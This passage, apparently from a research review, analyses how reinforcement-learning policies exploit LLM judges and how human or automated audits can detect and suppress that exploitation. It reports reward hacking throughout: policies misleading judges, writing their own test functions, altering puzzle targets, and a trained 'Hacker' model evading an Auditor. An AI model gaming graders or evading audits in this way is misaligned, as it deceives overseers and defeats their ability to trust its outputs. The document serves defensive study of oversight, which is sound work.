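AERO and AURA dealt with ordinary errors. Exploits differ because the policy has learned them from the judge's rewards. Suppose a judge, when asked repeatedly about the same answer, accepts a false claim of authority 60% of the time and an empty promise of a proof 99% of the time. Eight verdicts will split 98% of the time on the claim of authority, which makes it easy to flag, but only 8% of the time on the promise. The promise also earns more reward, so training moves the policy towards it. Vote splitting may therefore help to find exploits early in training but stop working as the policy shifts to exploits that the judge almost always accepts.

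A second judge doesn't always solve this. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges on ratings from gpt-oss-120b, a larger open model, then used those judges to train policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They also used the larger model in place of human reviewers, though they read some outputs themselves.

Some of the small judges scored without reasoning first. Most policies trained on them eventually earned the maximum score from their training judge while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell, so comparing the two scores would have exposed the exploitation. Other small judges reasoned before scoring, in a style learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. Policies trained on these judges earned high scores from both their training judge and gpt-oss-120b. When the researchers read 100 outputs from one of these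 policies, they found that it consistently misled the judges instead of doing the task.

That policy also misled GPT-4.1, which had played no part in its training. On creative-writing prompts from Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's answers to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time. The policy scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts, so using a second judge might have revealed a problem there. But another policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 86.2% on those prompts. Liu and colleagues did not measure disagreement on individual outputs, but judges can't disagree much about bad answers that they all rate highly.

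### How many independent opinions does a panel provide?

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much judges' errors overlap even when no policy is being optimized against them. Nine models from seven families classified whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority label from 100 human annotators served as the correct answer for each of 1,000 items.

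The *effective number of votes* is the panel size divided by the same design effect that corrects for correlated samples:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

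Disagreement was still informative. The panel's majority was wrong on 36.9% of the 681 items where the judges split and on 9.1% of the 319 where they were unanimous. A reviewer who read only split items would find errors four times as often as one who read only unanimous items. But about a tenth of the panel's errors were in unanimous verdicts, so that reviewer would miss them. Neyman allocation based on these error rates would reduce variance by only about 4% compared with proportional sampling, since the two strata have fairly similar standard deviations.

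Some of the disagreement also reflects real ambiguity. The judges tended to split more on items where the human annotators did too (correlation 0.30). Reviewing split verdicts first would therefore use part of the budget on items that one more human label can't settle.

Some systems, called cascades, start with a cheap judge and send only its low-confidence verdicts to another, usually stronger, judge. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports only small gains from cascades. Language-model judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised decision model, a cheaper kind of judge, even when they used more reasoning. A cascade would not have caught these errors, since it passes on only low-confidence verdicts. Sending every case to both judges would also have helped little, because they shared the same errors.

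### Would more varied judges help?

If related judges share errors, using less closely related ones should help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) supports this, finding that errors were substantially more correlated between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. Errors were also more correlated between more accurate models, so the benefit of mixing developers may shrink as models improve.

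But a later paper, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), found that judges from different providers were about as correlated with each other as judges from the same provider. In Kohli's panel, pairs from the same family had correlations of about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.39 across families. Each of the three most correlated pairs came from two different families. Keeping only the best judge in each family reduced the panel from 2.18 effective votes to 1.93. Asking the judges to reason step by step also made their errors more alike.

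The studies use different tasks and measures, so they don't rule out a useful mix of judges, but they show that a different brand name is weak evidence of independence. To choose judges, a developer can measure the correlation between them on a set of human-labelled rollouts. In Kohli, the correlations between pairs of judges ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. By the formula above, the least correlated pair would be worth 1.7 votes, most of what all nine judges provided together.

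The developer can also give less weight to agreement between judges that tend to make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* proposes a filter that does this by ranking an example lower when its support comes from judges with correlated errors. In auditing, the same idea would keep a rollout in the review queue even when several such judges accept it.

Human reviewers add more independent information than model judges. Kohli estimates that panels of annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the three datasets tested, about twice as many as the models. This is a good reason to use some human audits on verdicts that every judge accepts.

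### A minimum audit rate for confident verdicts

If reviewers never audit confident verdicts, they can't find an exploit that the judge confidently accepts, even with a larger budget. The table covers 20,000 rollouts, 200 of which are exploits, and a budget of 200 audits. As before, the judge is confident about 90% of its verdicts. The figures assume that reviewers recognise every exploit they read.

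| Audits of confident and unsure verdicts | Chance of finding an exploit if all are confident | Chance if all are unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Plain random sample | 87% | 87% |
| 147 confident, 53 unsure | 81% | 99.6% |
| 20 confident, 180 unsure | 20% | over 99.9% |
| 0 confident, 200 unsure | 0% | over 99.9% |

The Neyman allocation from the earlier example, which reviews 147 confident verdicts, does only slightly worse than random checks if exploits receive confident verdicts, and a good deal better if they receive unsure ones. Moving almost all reviews to the unsure stratum adds little more benefit and leaves a large gap in coverage of the confident verdicts.

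Auditing only unsure verdicts also makes the overall error rate impossible to estimate. If 10% of verdicts are unsure and 30% of those are wrong, they add three percentage points to the overall rate. Confident verdicts could add anything from zero to 90 points, so the overall rate could be anywhere between 3% and 93%. Suppose exploitation raises the error rate among confident verdicts from 2% to 20%. The overall rate climbs from 4.8% to 21%, but reviewers still find errors in 30% of the verdicts they read and see no sign of the change.

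Every stratum therefore needs random audits at more than a token rate. With only 20 audits among 18,000 confident verdicts, each audit represents 900 rollouts, so a single error moves the estimated overall rate by 4.5 percentage points. It is better to calculate the minimum rate from the exploit share the developer wants to detect. For a share of 5%, the 59 random audits that the detection formula requires must all be of confident verdicts, however many unsure ones reviewers also read.

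These audits can then guide the next allocation. If the audits show that the error rate among confident verdicts has risen to 20%, Neyman allocation reduces the unsure verdicts' share of labels from 27% to about 11%, and the rest go to confident ones.

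## Should reviewers read the highest-scoring outputs first?

Exploits that the judge accepts with high confidence won't appear among its low-confidence verdicts, but they must still earn reward, so reviewers can look for them among the highest-scoring outputs. This can reduce the number of audits several-fold, but it can also fail badly because some exploits only raise a worthless answer to an average score.

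### Why training moves towards the top scores

Suppose a policy has three possible responses to a prompt, and the judge overrates one of them (the numbers are invented).

| Response | Share before training | True quality | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 80% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Good answer | 19% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Empty answer with a trick | 1% | 0.1 | 1.0 |

Many training methods maximise the judge's score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best possible policy under this rule gives each response a probability proportional to

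starting probability × e^(score/β)

A smaller β lets training push harder towards high scores.

| β | Ordinary | Good | Trick | Judge's average | True average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 19% | 1% | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| 0.25 | 53% | 42% | 5% | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| 0.1 | 13% | 63% | 24% | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| 0.05 | under 1% | 26% | 74% | 0.95 | 0.28 |

The judge's average score keeps rising, while true quality improves at first and then collapses. The trick comes to dominate the outputs because it has the highest score, even though it began as one response in a hundred. If the judge had scored it 0.5, that score would still be 0.4 too high, but at β = 0.05 only about one response in 7,700 would be a trick.

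Real training usually stops short of this optimum, and GRPO also rescales the scores within each group, but training still favours the highest-scoring outputs in a similar way. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) describes training on human preferences with the same kind of exponential formula and also concludes that it can amplify errors in the reward.

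If every prompt behaved like this one, a step of 256 rollouts would contain two or three tricks before training had changed anything. They would be the step's highest-scoring outputs, so a reviewer who read only the top three would probably see one.

### How much do errors at the top matter?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, use this formula to argue that over-optimisation, the fall in true quality while reward keeps rising, comes mainly from errors in the high-reward region. They express true quality as a percentile from 0 to 1 and let the judge shuffle the ranks without changing the overall distribution of scores. The policy then moves equally far from the starting model whatever mistakes the judge makes, and its average true quality is

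∫ q(u) e^(u/β) du / ∫ e^(u/β) du

where *q(u)* is the true percentile of a response with score *u* and both integrals run from 0 to 1. At β = 0.1, the top tenth of scores carries 63% of the weight and the bottom tenth less than 0.01%.

They also calculated what happens when a judge ranks part of the range in reverse. With half the range reversed, their formula gives these averages.

| β | Correct judge | Worst half reversed | Best half reversed |
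|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Zhang and colleagues found that a judge's errors among the worst responses hardly matter. When the errors are among the best responses, the policy improves under light training and then loses most of the gain. A judge that misgrades most responses can still come close to the best achievable result at moderate training strength, provided it ranks the top 10% correctly.

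The argument assumes that responses of equal quality always get equal scores. A judge that rewards self-praise breaks this assumption by scoring equally good answers differently. Reversing the order of the best half is also a mild error because it only puts middling responses first, whereas an exploit can put a worthless one first, as in the three-response example.

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each prompt, and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini scored answers against it. They trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on those scores. To improve a rubric, they showed GPT-4.1 two answers from other models and had it turn the differences into new criteria. GPT-4.1 also measured the results in place of human reviewers. It compared the policy's answers with those of a stronger version of the same model, and its preferences were the standard for judging the rubrics' accuracy.

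| Rubric | Accuracy on strong answers | Accuracy on weaker answers | Policy's win rate, medical prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 40.3% | 66.2% | 21.7% |
| Refined with one pair from a good model | 42.2% | 67.9% | 22.4% |
| Refined with one pair from a better model | 45.8% | 66.7% | 26.5% |
| Refined with four such pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 31.4% |
| Refined with four pairs from several top models | 47.9% | 69.8% | 34.4% |

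(Accuracy can fall below 50% because a tie counted as an error.)

The fairest comparison is between the two rubrics refined with a single pair. The one refined with the better model's pair was more accurate on strong answers and less accurate on weaker ones, and the policy trained on it did better. But accuracy on strong answers can't fully explain the results, since the last rubric was slightly less accurate on them than the one before it and still produced the best policy. In longer runs, policies trained on the unrefined rubrics or those refined with one pair peaked early and then declined fast, while those trained on the most refined rubrics kept performing well until late in training.

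Based on the accuracy figures, human reviewers should probably compare two high-scoring answers to the same prompt, because these are the pairs the rubrics most often ranked wrongly or could not rank.

### Testing whether high scores mean good answers

*Best-of-N selection* puts similar pressure on a judge without any training. A model writes *N* answers to a prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest score. With 64 answers, that answer is in the top 1% of the score distribution nearly half the time.

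Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, measure how trustworthy that region is by its *tail excess*:

tail excess = share correct among the highest-scoring answers − share correct among all answers

If the tail excess is negative, choosing from the top is worse than choosing at random. The calculation covered 13 reward models on five tasks, using public data with 32 answers per prompt and counting the top four as the highest-scoring. The correctness labels came from answer keys and automated tests, not human reviewers. The method as run needs a label for all 32 answers, so reviewing 100 prompts would take 3,200 human verdicts. A developer who wanted only the sign of the tail excess could label the top four and a few random answers per prompt.

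The tail excess was negative in six of the 65 model-task combinations, all on a set of Python programming problems. With one reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, correctness was highest when it chose between two answers and 5.9 percentage points lower when it chose among 32. With three other reward models, choosing among any number of answers was worse than taking one at random.

The tail excess also predicted where a smaller *N* would help. Gui and colleagues used half of each dataset to calculate it and choose a limit on *N*, then tested the limit on the other half. The limit gave a statistically clear benefit in nine of 130 tests. When each of those nine was paired with each of the others, the test with the clear benefit had the lower tail excess in 98.3% of pairs. The reward model's ordinary ranking accuracy identified the right test in 97.2% of pairs, so the tail excess had no clear advantage.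 A measure based on the spread of the top scores, which needs no labels, was right in 35.5%, worse than chance.

However, a judge's ranking accuracy doesn't always show whether its highest-scoring answers are good. In one simulation, a judge ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly, yet picking its top-scoring answer from a larger set eventually gave worse results. The judge's errors varied most on bad answers, so the very highest scores tended to go to bad answers that it had overrated by chance.

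Eight of the nine cases came from the programming task, so it is hard to say how well the method would work on essays or medical advice. A good result also doesn't guarantee that the method will work in larger searches. If a flaw affects only the top 0.1% of scores, the best of 32 answers will have it about 3% of the time, while the best of 1,000 will have it 63% of the time. Training can optimize for the score much more strongly than choosing the best of 32 does. It also changes which answers the policy writes, so developers would have to repeat the test during the run.

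### When does starting at the top save audits?

Suppose exploits make up 1% of all rollouts but 8% of the top-scoring tenth. By the detection formula for random spot checks, reviewers need to audit 36 rollouts from the top tenth for a 95% chance of finding at least one exploit, compared with 299 from the whole run. If they recognise only 60% of exploits, they need to audit 61 and 498 respectively.

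In this example, the top-scoring tenth of rollouts contains 80% of the exploits. If exploits got only average scores, the top tenth might contain hardly any. Suppose exploits made up 0.1% of the top tenth but still 1% of all rollouts. Reviewers would then need to audit 2,995 rollouts from the top tenth for a 95% chance of finding an exploit, and the planned 36 audits would have a 4% chance. Auditing 36 rollouts chosen at random from the full set would have a 30% chance.

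Nobody knows in advance which case applies, so it makes sense to split the budget.

| How reviewers spend 100 audits | Chance of finding an exploit if exploits are 8% of the top tenth | Chance if they are 0.1% of the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| All random | 63% | 63% |
| All in the top tenth | over 99.9% | 10% |
| 50 in the top tenth, 50 random | 99% | 42% |

These figures assume reviewers who recognise every exploit.

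An exploit with an average score can still do a lot of damage, because its advantage depends on the other rollouts for the same prompt. Suppose honest answers score about 0.2 on hard prompts and 0.9 on easy ones, and a trick raises a bad answer to 0.6 on a hard prompt. That answer would fall well below the top tenth of the whole batch, but it would have the highest score in its own group and a large positive advantage. Reviewers who read the top scores across the whole batch would see almost only easy prompts, although in Lyu and colleagues' runs exploitation took hold only on hard ones.

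It is therefore better to rank rollouts within each prompt's group and read some of the top-scoring ones. This saves less review effort, because with groups of eight the top-scoring rollouts make up an eighth of the total, and most of those on easy prompts will be good answers.

### Rewards with no useful top

If the judge only passes or fails each answer, all accepted rollouts share the top score, so reading the highest-scoring ones only means skipping the rejected ones. Reviewers can also choose among the accepted rollouts by how many rollouts in the group passed.

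Graded scores can also stop separating the top outputs during training. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) observed in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* that reward models often give nearly identical scores to all the answers in a group, especially late in training, when the answers have become more alike. Many of the policies that Liu and colleagues trained ended up with the maximum score. When scores bunch together, a fixed cutoff such as 0.99 could select almost every rollout, and which outputs make the top tenth would depend on how the software breaks ties. Developers should break ties at random so that reviewers don't keep reading whichever outputs come first in the file.

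### What to compare the top with

Good answers score highly too, so a feature that is common among top scorers may be part of what makes them good. If 60% of high-scoring medical answers end by advising a visit to a doctor, reviewers need to know how often average-scoring answers do the same. The advice would be worth investigating if the rate were 10%, but a rate of 55% would be little reason for suspicion. Even at 10%, the advice may be right. Reviewers still have to decide whether it improves the answers, preferably by comparing answers with and without it before seeing the scores.

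The developer can test the judge more directly by deleting the suspicious sentence and having the judge score the answer again. A large drop shows that the sentence raised the score, but a person or another trustworthy source has to determine whether it should have.

Reviewers can also compare the highest-scoring outputs with earlier ones. The highest scorers at one checkpoint can show that the policy has learned a shortcut, but not when it learned it, which the developer needs to know to choose a clean checkpoint. Wang and colleagues describe four individual searches by software agents through the logs of CHERRL, their testbed with planted biases. Three agents first sampled outputs from the whole run, identified a suspicious pattern, and then narrowed down the steps where it became common. All three estimates were within two steps of the reference onset.

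The fourth agent, an exploratory version on a different model, mostly compared the first checkpoint with the last. It recognised the exploitation but dated its onset to step 631, the final checkpoint, whereas the reference onset was step 116. A developer who trusted that date and restored a checkpoint from just before it would keep about 500 steps of exploitation.

Access to scores didn't make up for a weak search, either. Wang and colleagues tested two step-by-step monitors, and the one that saw the scores missed as many runs as the other and dated the rest less accurately.

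Human auditors should look beyond the latest high-scoring outputs. They should first identify a possible shortcut, then measure how common it is at widely spaced checkpoints, and then look closely at the part of training where it becomes more common. A convincing report would show that the shortcut was rare before that period, became common during it, and continued to earn reward afterwards.

Much of this work needs little human reading. Once a reviewer notices that many answers end with the same phrase, a text search can count that phrase in every saved output. For a vaguer pattern, such as falsely claiming to meet a requirement, a person or another model would need to label a sample from each checkpoint.

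### A protocol for reading high scorers

The protocol below combines these ideas, but none of the experiments tested it as a whole. Zhang et al. and Gui et al. used no human reviewers, and the human annotators in CHERRL read outputs sampled by training period, not by score. The savings from having people read the highest-scoring outputs first are therefore calculated rather than measured.

The developer separates the task types first, because a score of 0.8 may be ordinary for summaries and exceptional for proofs. Within each type, the software ranks the rollouts in each prompt's group and divides them into bands, such as the winner, the rest of the upper half, and the lower half. Reviewers read some outputs from every band, with extra audits for the winners. Each band needs enough outputs to support a comparison. Wang and colleagues measured how common a shortcut was among outputs scoring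 at least 0.99, and skipped any training step with fewer than 20 such outputs.

Next, reviewers compare the highest-scoring outputs from early and late in training for the same prompts. If the prompts differ, a change in the questions can look like a change in the policy. Training runs don't always repeat prompts, so the developer may need to set aside a fixed group and generate fresh answers at each checkpoint. Reviewers should see the early and late answers in random order, with the training step and score hidden. In CHERRL, five annotators labeled 120 outputs this way after learning which shortcut to look for, and all five agreed on 85.

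The software can also flag prompts whose scores have jumped. If a prompt's answers averaged about 0.2 at each of the last three checkpoints and now average 0.6, a reviewer should read them, even though 0.6 isn't high for the batch. This could catch exploits that never reach the batch's top scores. A jump doesn't prove exploitation, since the policy may have learned to solve the problem. Basing the threshold on each prompt's usual variation would keep noisy prompts from filling the queue. Exploitation that develops slowly may never cause a jump, so this check could miss it.

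Using the same audits to estimate the share of exploits in a run requires inverse-probability weights, as it does when reviewers favour unsure verdicts. Suppose a run has 20,000 rollouts, and reviewers read 100 of the 2,000 in the top score band and 100 of the other 18,000. They find eight exploits in the top band and none elsewhere. The weighted estimate is about 160 exploits, or 0.8% of the run, while the unweighted rate is 4%.

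The exploit share in the lower bands is still uncertain. By the rule of three, 100 clean audits there are consistent with a share of up to about 3%, which would be another 540 exploits. This estimate should exclude rollouts that reviewers read because of a score jump or any other suspicion.

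## Can audit results stop exploitation as well as reveal it?

If a reviewer catches an exploit before the policy update, the developer can replace the judge's score with a lower one, which may steer training away from the exploit. Li and colleagues separate the choice of which accepted rollouts to audit (*selection*) from the choice of what reward to give a caught exploit (*correction*). In their experiments, a poor choice of either let exploitation continue despite thousands of audits.

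### Which exploits gain the most?

As in groups of eight, an accepted rollout gains more when the judge accepts few of its siblings. If the judge accepts *k* rollouts in a group of 16, each accepted one gets an advantage of

√(15(16 − k) / 16k)

| Accepted rollouts in the group | Advantage of each |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 |
| 4 | 1.68 |
| 8 | 0.97 |
| 12 | 0.56 |
| 15 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 0 |

An exploit that is the only accepted rollout in its group gets 15 times the advantage of an exploit with 14 accepted siblings. If accepted rollouts are equally likely to be exploits in both groups, an audit is worth much more in the first group.

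Li and colleagues therefore sort a batch's groups by their number of accepted rollouts. They audit every accepted rollout in the group with the fewest, then move to the next group, and continue until they have used the budget. The budget is a fixed share of all accepted rollouts in the batch. If the next group is too large for what remains, they audit it with a probability that keeps the average number of audits on budget.

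### Why removing the reward isn't enough

An accepted rollout earns reward *a*, and a properly formatted rollout that the judge rejects earns *b*. Li and colleagues recommend giving a caught exploit 2*b* − *a*, which is as far below *b* as *a* is above it. The obvious correction would be to give it *b*, as if the judge had rejected it. In their programming task, *a* is 3.5 and *b* is 0.5, so a caught exploit receives −2.5.

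The table shows what happens to four exploits in a group of 16 rollouts. In the first case, the judge rejected the other 12. In the second, four of the other 12 are correct answers and the judge rejected the remaining eight.

| Reward for the exploits | Exploits' advantage, no correct answers | Exploits' advantage, four correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 (not caught) | +1.68 | +0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.56 |
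| −2.5 | −1.68 | −1.37 |

When a group has no correct answers, giving caught exploits a reward of 0.5 makes all 16 rewards equal, so the update does not train the model against them. A reward of −2.5 instead reverses the sign of every advantage. The difference matters most on hard prompts, where groups often contain no correct answer.

Reducing the reward only partway would achieve even less. If the exploits in the first group received 2.0 instead of 3.5, they would still have the highest reward, and dividing by the standard deviation would restore their advantage to +1.68.

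In the first group, the reversal also makes ordinary failures more likely, because the 12 rejected answers now have an advantage of +0.56. The update moves the policy away from the exploit but can't train it to do the task.

### Adding up the push on exploits

Li and colleagues compare audit rules by adding up the advantages of the exploits in each group after any correction, dividing by the group size, and summing the results over all groups. The update favours exploits on balance if this total is positive and should discourage them if it is negative.

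Suppose a batch has 20 groups of 16 rollouts. The judge accepted two exploits in each of ten groups and ten exploits in each of the other ten, and rejected everything else. All 120 accepted rollouts are therefore exploits. Each one that is caught receives a reward of 2*b* − *a*.

| Accepted rollouts audited | Total push on exploits |
|---|---|
| None | +7.9 |
| A tenth, fewest passes first | +4.0 |
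| A third, in random groups | +2.6 |
| A third, fewest passes first | −0.4 |

Random group audits at this budget reverse a third of the push toward exploits, so exploits still gain. Random audits would have to cover more than half the groups to make the net push negative. Auditing the groups with the fewest passes first covers all ten of the smaller groups with 20 audits, half the budget. The other 20 audits go to two of the larger groups.

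Li and colleagues prove that their rule gives the lowest total among rules that audit whole groups, choose them only by the number of passes, and give every caught exploit the same reward. The proof requires that an audit's value doesn't increase with the number of passes. In 144 comparisons on data from their two tasks, their rule was the best of these rules in 123 and very close to the best in the others.

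### What the audits did in training

In the first task, Qwen3-4B was trained on LeetCode programming problems and could pass by writing its own test function, which the grader then ran. In the second, Qwen2.5-3B was trained on Countdown-Code, the arithmetic puzzle that Khalifa and colleagues had used, and could cheat by changing the target number. The judge in both tasks was a program. A strong verifier stood in for human reviewers, running the real tests on LeetCode and checking the original numbers and target on Countdown-Code. Training started from checkpoints where about a quarter of rollouts were exploits and continued for 40 steps.

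The LeetCode results below come from three runs per audit rule and one run without audits. Each rule had a budget of a third of the accepted rollouts and gave caught exploits −2.5.

| What the strong verifier audited | Exploit share in the last ten steps | Audits per run |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53% | 0 |
| Single rollouts at random | 46% to 56% | about 2,700 |
| Whole groups at random | 36% to 52% | 2,451 to 2,714 |
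| Whole groups, fewest passes first | under 0.2% | 1,314 to 1,385 |

In the first five steps, 55% to 63% of audits under the fewest-passes-first rule caught an exploit, compared with 44% to 46% of random group audits. The rule also found exploits where they gained most. On problems kept out of training, policies trained with random group audits still produced exploits 49% to 62% of the time, compared with at most 0.3% under fewest passes first. The share of correct answers did not detectably differ.

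The exploit share also leaves out part of the problem. After training with random group audits, 84% to 95% of responses, including nearly all the correct ones, contained their own test function. Under fewest passes first, fewer than 0.4% did. A reviewer who checks only whether the solution works would approve correct answers that contain such a function, and training would keep reinforcing the behavior. Reviewers should record attempts to trick the judge even when the answer is right.

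The reward given to caught exploits mattered as much as the choice of which groups to audit. In single LeetCode runs, a reward of 0.5 left an exploit share of 46% when auditing the eight groups with the fewest passes at each step, and 42% when auditing eight random groups. Changing the reward to −2.5 while auditing the groups with the fewest passes reduced the share to 0.04%. When every accepted rollout was audited, a reward of 0.5 still left between 1% and 21% exploits in three runs, while a reward of −2.5 left none.

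On Countdown-Code, the only run that tested random group audits ended with 50% exploits, while the matching run that used the fewest-passes-first rule ended with 0.08%. The policy trained with fewest-passes-first audits also solved 5.3 percentage points more of the test problems.

### How small can the budget be?

On LeetCode, auditing 10% of accepted rollouts failed, leaving exploit shares of 40% and 45% in two runs. Auditing 20% reduced them to 0.1% and 0.3%. But 20% was not enough in a run that started from a later checkpoint, after 120 unaudited steps instead of 80, where the same rule left an exploit share of 31%.

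A budget of 10% could work with a stronger correction. Li and colleagues multiplied the change in the audited groups' advantages by 3.1, and exploits nearly disappeared in a single run that used 456 audits. Raising the penalty from −2.5 to −11.5 was less successful. Exploits fell to 2% around steps 16 to 20 but climbed back to 10% by the end, then rose above 40% when the run was continued.

Better selection could save audits too. In one Countdown-Code run, a selection rule given the correct labels in advance matched "fewest passes first" with 648 audits instead of 1,403, mainly by skipping groups where an audit would change nothing. Nobody has those labels beforehand, but the gap shows how many audits a good guess about where the exploits are might save.

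### Can the push predict whether an audit rule will work?

Li and colleagues calculated the total push on about 1,000 prompts at the starting checkpoint, before any audited training. If it was negative, they predicted an exploit share below 2% in the last ten steps, and if it was positive, a share of at least 10%. The predictions were right in 33 of 39 runs. They had recorded predictions in advance for 16 of those runs, and 13 were right, including those for the runs where auditing failed at a 10% budget and succeeded at 20%. The other three runs ended between the two thresholds, closer to the predicted one.

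This is good evidence that the calculation captures something important, but the 39 runs include many repeats of similar designs, and Li and colleagues didn't compare the predictions with a simpler rule. The size of the push also predicted training results poorly. A more elaborate selection rule made the total more negative but still trained worse, ending with 48% exploits in the late-starting LeetCode comparison, compared with 31% for the fewest-passes-first rule.

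Predicting with human reviewers would also be expensive. One Countdown-Code panel contained 5,250 accepted rollouts, and the strong verifier checked them all.

### Inverse-probability corrections

Developers can also apply inverse-probability weights to rewards. If each exploit has a probability *p* of an audit and should receive *c* on average, a caught one gets

a + (c − a) / p

In Countdown-Code, *a* is 1.2 and *p* is 0.28, so 72% of exploits escape and keep their 1.2. To bring the average down to the intended −0.8, each caught exploit gets about −5.9.

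Dividing by the group's standard deviation stops this correction from working as intended. In a group of eight, no advantage can be lower than −2.47, however large the penalty. Suppose a group has four exploits and four rejected answers, and the audits catch one exploit. Its advantage is −2.42, but the other three exploits each get +0.59 because the huge penalty pulls down the group's average. Averaged over all possible audit outcomes, the group's push on exploits is +0.02, compared with +0.47 without audits and −0.47 if the strong verifier checked everything. The correction therefore nearly cancels the push but doesn't reverse it. In single training runs, this method left an exploit rate of 19% with the division and 0.8% without it.

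Another solution, which Li and colleagues take from Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman, corrects the advantages after the division. The developer audits randomly selected whole groups and calculates each group's advantages twice, once with the judge's rewards and once with the audited ones. The developer then divides the difference between the two by the group's audit probability and adds the result to the original advantages. On average, this gives the same update as auditing everything.

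All the methods below reduced exploits on Countdown-Code to 2.2% or less in the last ten steps, in three runs each. They differed in how many test problems the policy could solve afterwards.

| Method | Audits per run | Test accuracy compared with fewest passes first |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest passes first | about 1,400 | – |
| Inverse-probability rewards, no division | about 1,300 | 6.1 to 11.8 points lower |
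| Inverse-probability advantages | about 1,400 | 8.0 to 11.5 points lower |
| Audit every accepted rollout | about 5,000 | from 2.2 points lower to 2.1 higher |

The inverse-probability methods probably lost accuracy because of noise, since a few audited rollouts or groups receive very large corrections while the rest receive none. Their target isn't the cause, because they aim for the same average update as a full audit, which did well. On LeetCode, the advantage correction showed no detectable loss of accuracy, though accuracy there barely changed even when exploitation was widespread.

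### Correcting the update instead of the reward

Moya and colleagues keep the rewards unchanged and subtract a correction from the policy update. Let *g* be the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters raises the judge's acceptance rate fastest, and *h* the direction that raises the probability of exploits fastest. Training on the judge's reward follows *g*. Audits provide an estimate of *h*, which can't be determined from the training record.

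Subtracting *h* discourages exploits, but it can also lower the acceptance rate and suppress correct answers. Moya and colleagues therefore first remove the part of *h* that points along *g*:

h_⊥ = h − ((g · h) / (g · g)) g

The *projected audit correction* changes the update from *g* to *g* − λh_⊥, where λ sets the correction's strength. To a first approximation, the correction does not change the acceptance rate. If the judge accepts every correct answer, accepted rollouts are either correct or exploits, so any probability the correction removes from exploits goes to correct answers.

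For example, suppose a policy has two parameters, with *g* = (1, 0), *h* = (0.6, 0.8) and λ = 1. Then h_⊥ is (0, 0.8), and the probabilities change at these rates.

| Update | Accepted rollouts | Exploits | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | +1.00 | +0.60 | +0.40 |
| Subtract all of h | +0.40 | −0.40 | +0.80 |
| Projected correction | +1.00 | −0.04 | +1.04 |

The projected correction only just works here. If λ were below about 0.94, exploits would still increase, though more slowly. The guarantee also assumes accurate labels, very small training steps, and audits that either cover all the exploits the policy might produce or point in a similar enough direction.

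Moya and colleagues tested the method on their digit-replacement task, again with exact automated labels instead of human reviewers. Ordinary training had reduced the share of correct answers from 30.5% to 2.2%, averaged over five runs with random audits.

| Share of accepted rollouts audited | Correct, projected correction | Correct, without projection |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97.2% | 98.4% |
| 50% | 93.9% | 97.2% |
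| 25% | 95.2% | 96.1% |

The projection helped the policy improve sooner, but it didn't lead to a better final policy. With full auditing, 85.0% of answers were correct after five of the 20 rounds when the projection was used, compared with 65.6% without it. At the lowest audit rate, the projected method needed only 72 audits per run.

Random audits of a quarter of accepted rollouts were enough here, whereas Li and colleagues' random audits of a third failed. One plausible reason is that Moya and colleagues made each correction at least as large as the ordinary training step, so a few audits could outweigh the judge's reward. On Countdown-Code, however, their original method broke the policy in a single step, and an adapted version had a 65% exploit rate, compared with 15% when Li and colleagues removed the projection. The adapted version falls outside the original guarantee, so its failure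 doesn't refute the theory, but the method needs testing before it is used on a new task.

### How the policy adapts to the audit rule

Once audits change rewards, the selection rule becomes part of what the policy optimises. With the LeetCode rewards, an exploit that has a probability π of an audit earns on average

3.5 − 6π

An honest failure earns a reward of 0.5, so exploiting earns more on average unless π is above one half. If audits cover a random third of accepted rollouts, an exploit still earns an average of 1.5. If the groups with the fewest passes are audited first, exploits earn about −2.5 in the groups the audits reach and 3.5 in the rest. Because training still rewards exploits in the unaudited groups, a policy can drift towards them even if it has no information about the audits.

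Something like this happened in Li and colleagues' LeetCode runs where caught exploits received a reward of only 0.5. Exploitation spread until groups with at least 12 accepted rollouts out of 16 contained over 80% of the exploits, up from about half. The groups with the fewest passes then held no more exploits than randomly chosen ones, so the selection rule had lost its advantage. More exploits mean more passes per group, so this pattern could arise from exploitation spreading for any reason and doesn't show that the policy learned to avoid audits. When caught exploits received −2.5 instead, exploitation collapsed within about ten steps, before it could move into the high-pass groups.

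A policy can learn to evade an auditor if training rewards it for doing so. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained one model, the Hacker, to earn high scores from a fixed judge while avoiding detection by a second model, the Auditor. They kept training the Auditor on the Hacker's new tricks and on a store of older ones it still missed. The Auditor's input was the judge's internal representations of each answer, and no person labelled the Hacker's outputs. They then froze the Auditor and used it to reduce the rewards for suspicious answers while training a new policy.

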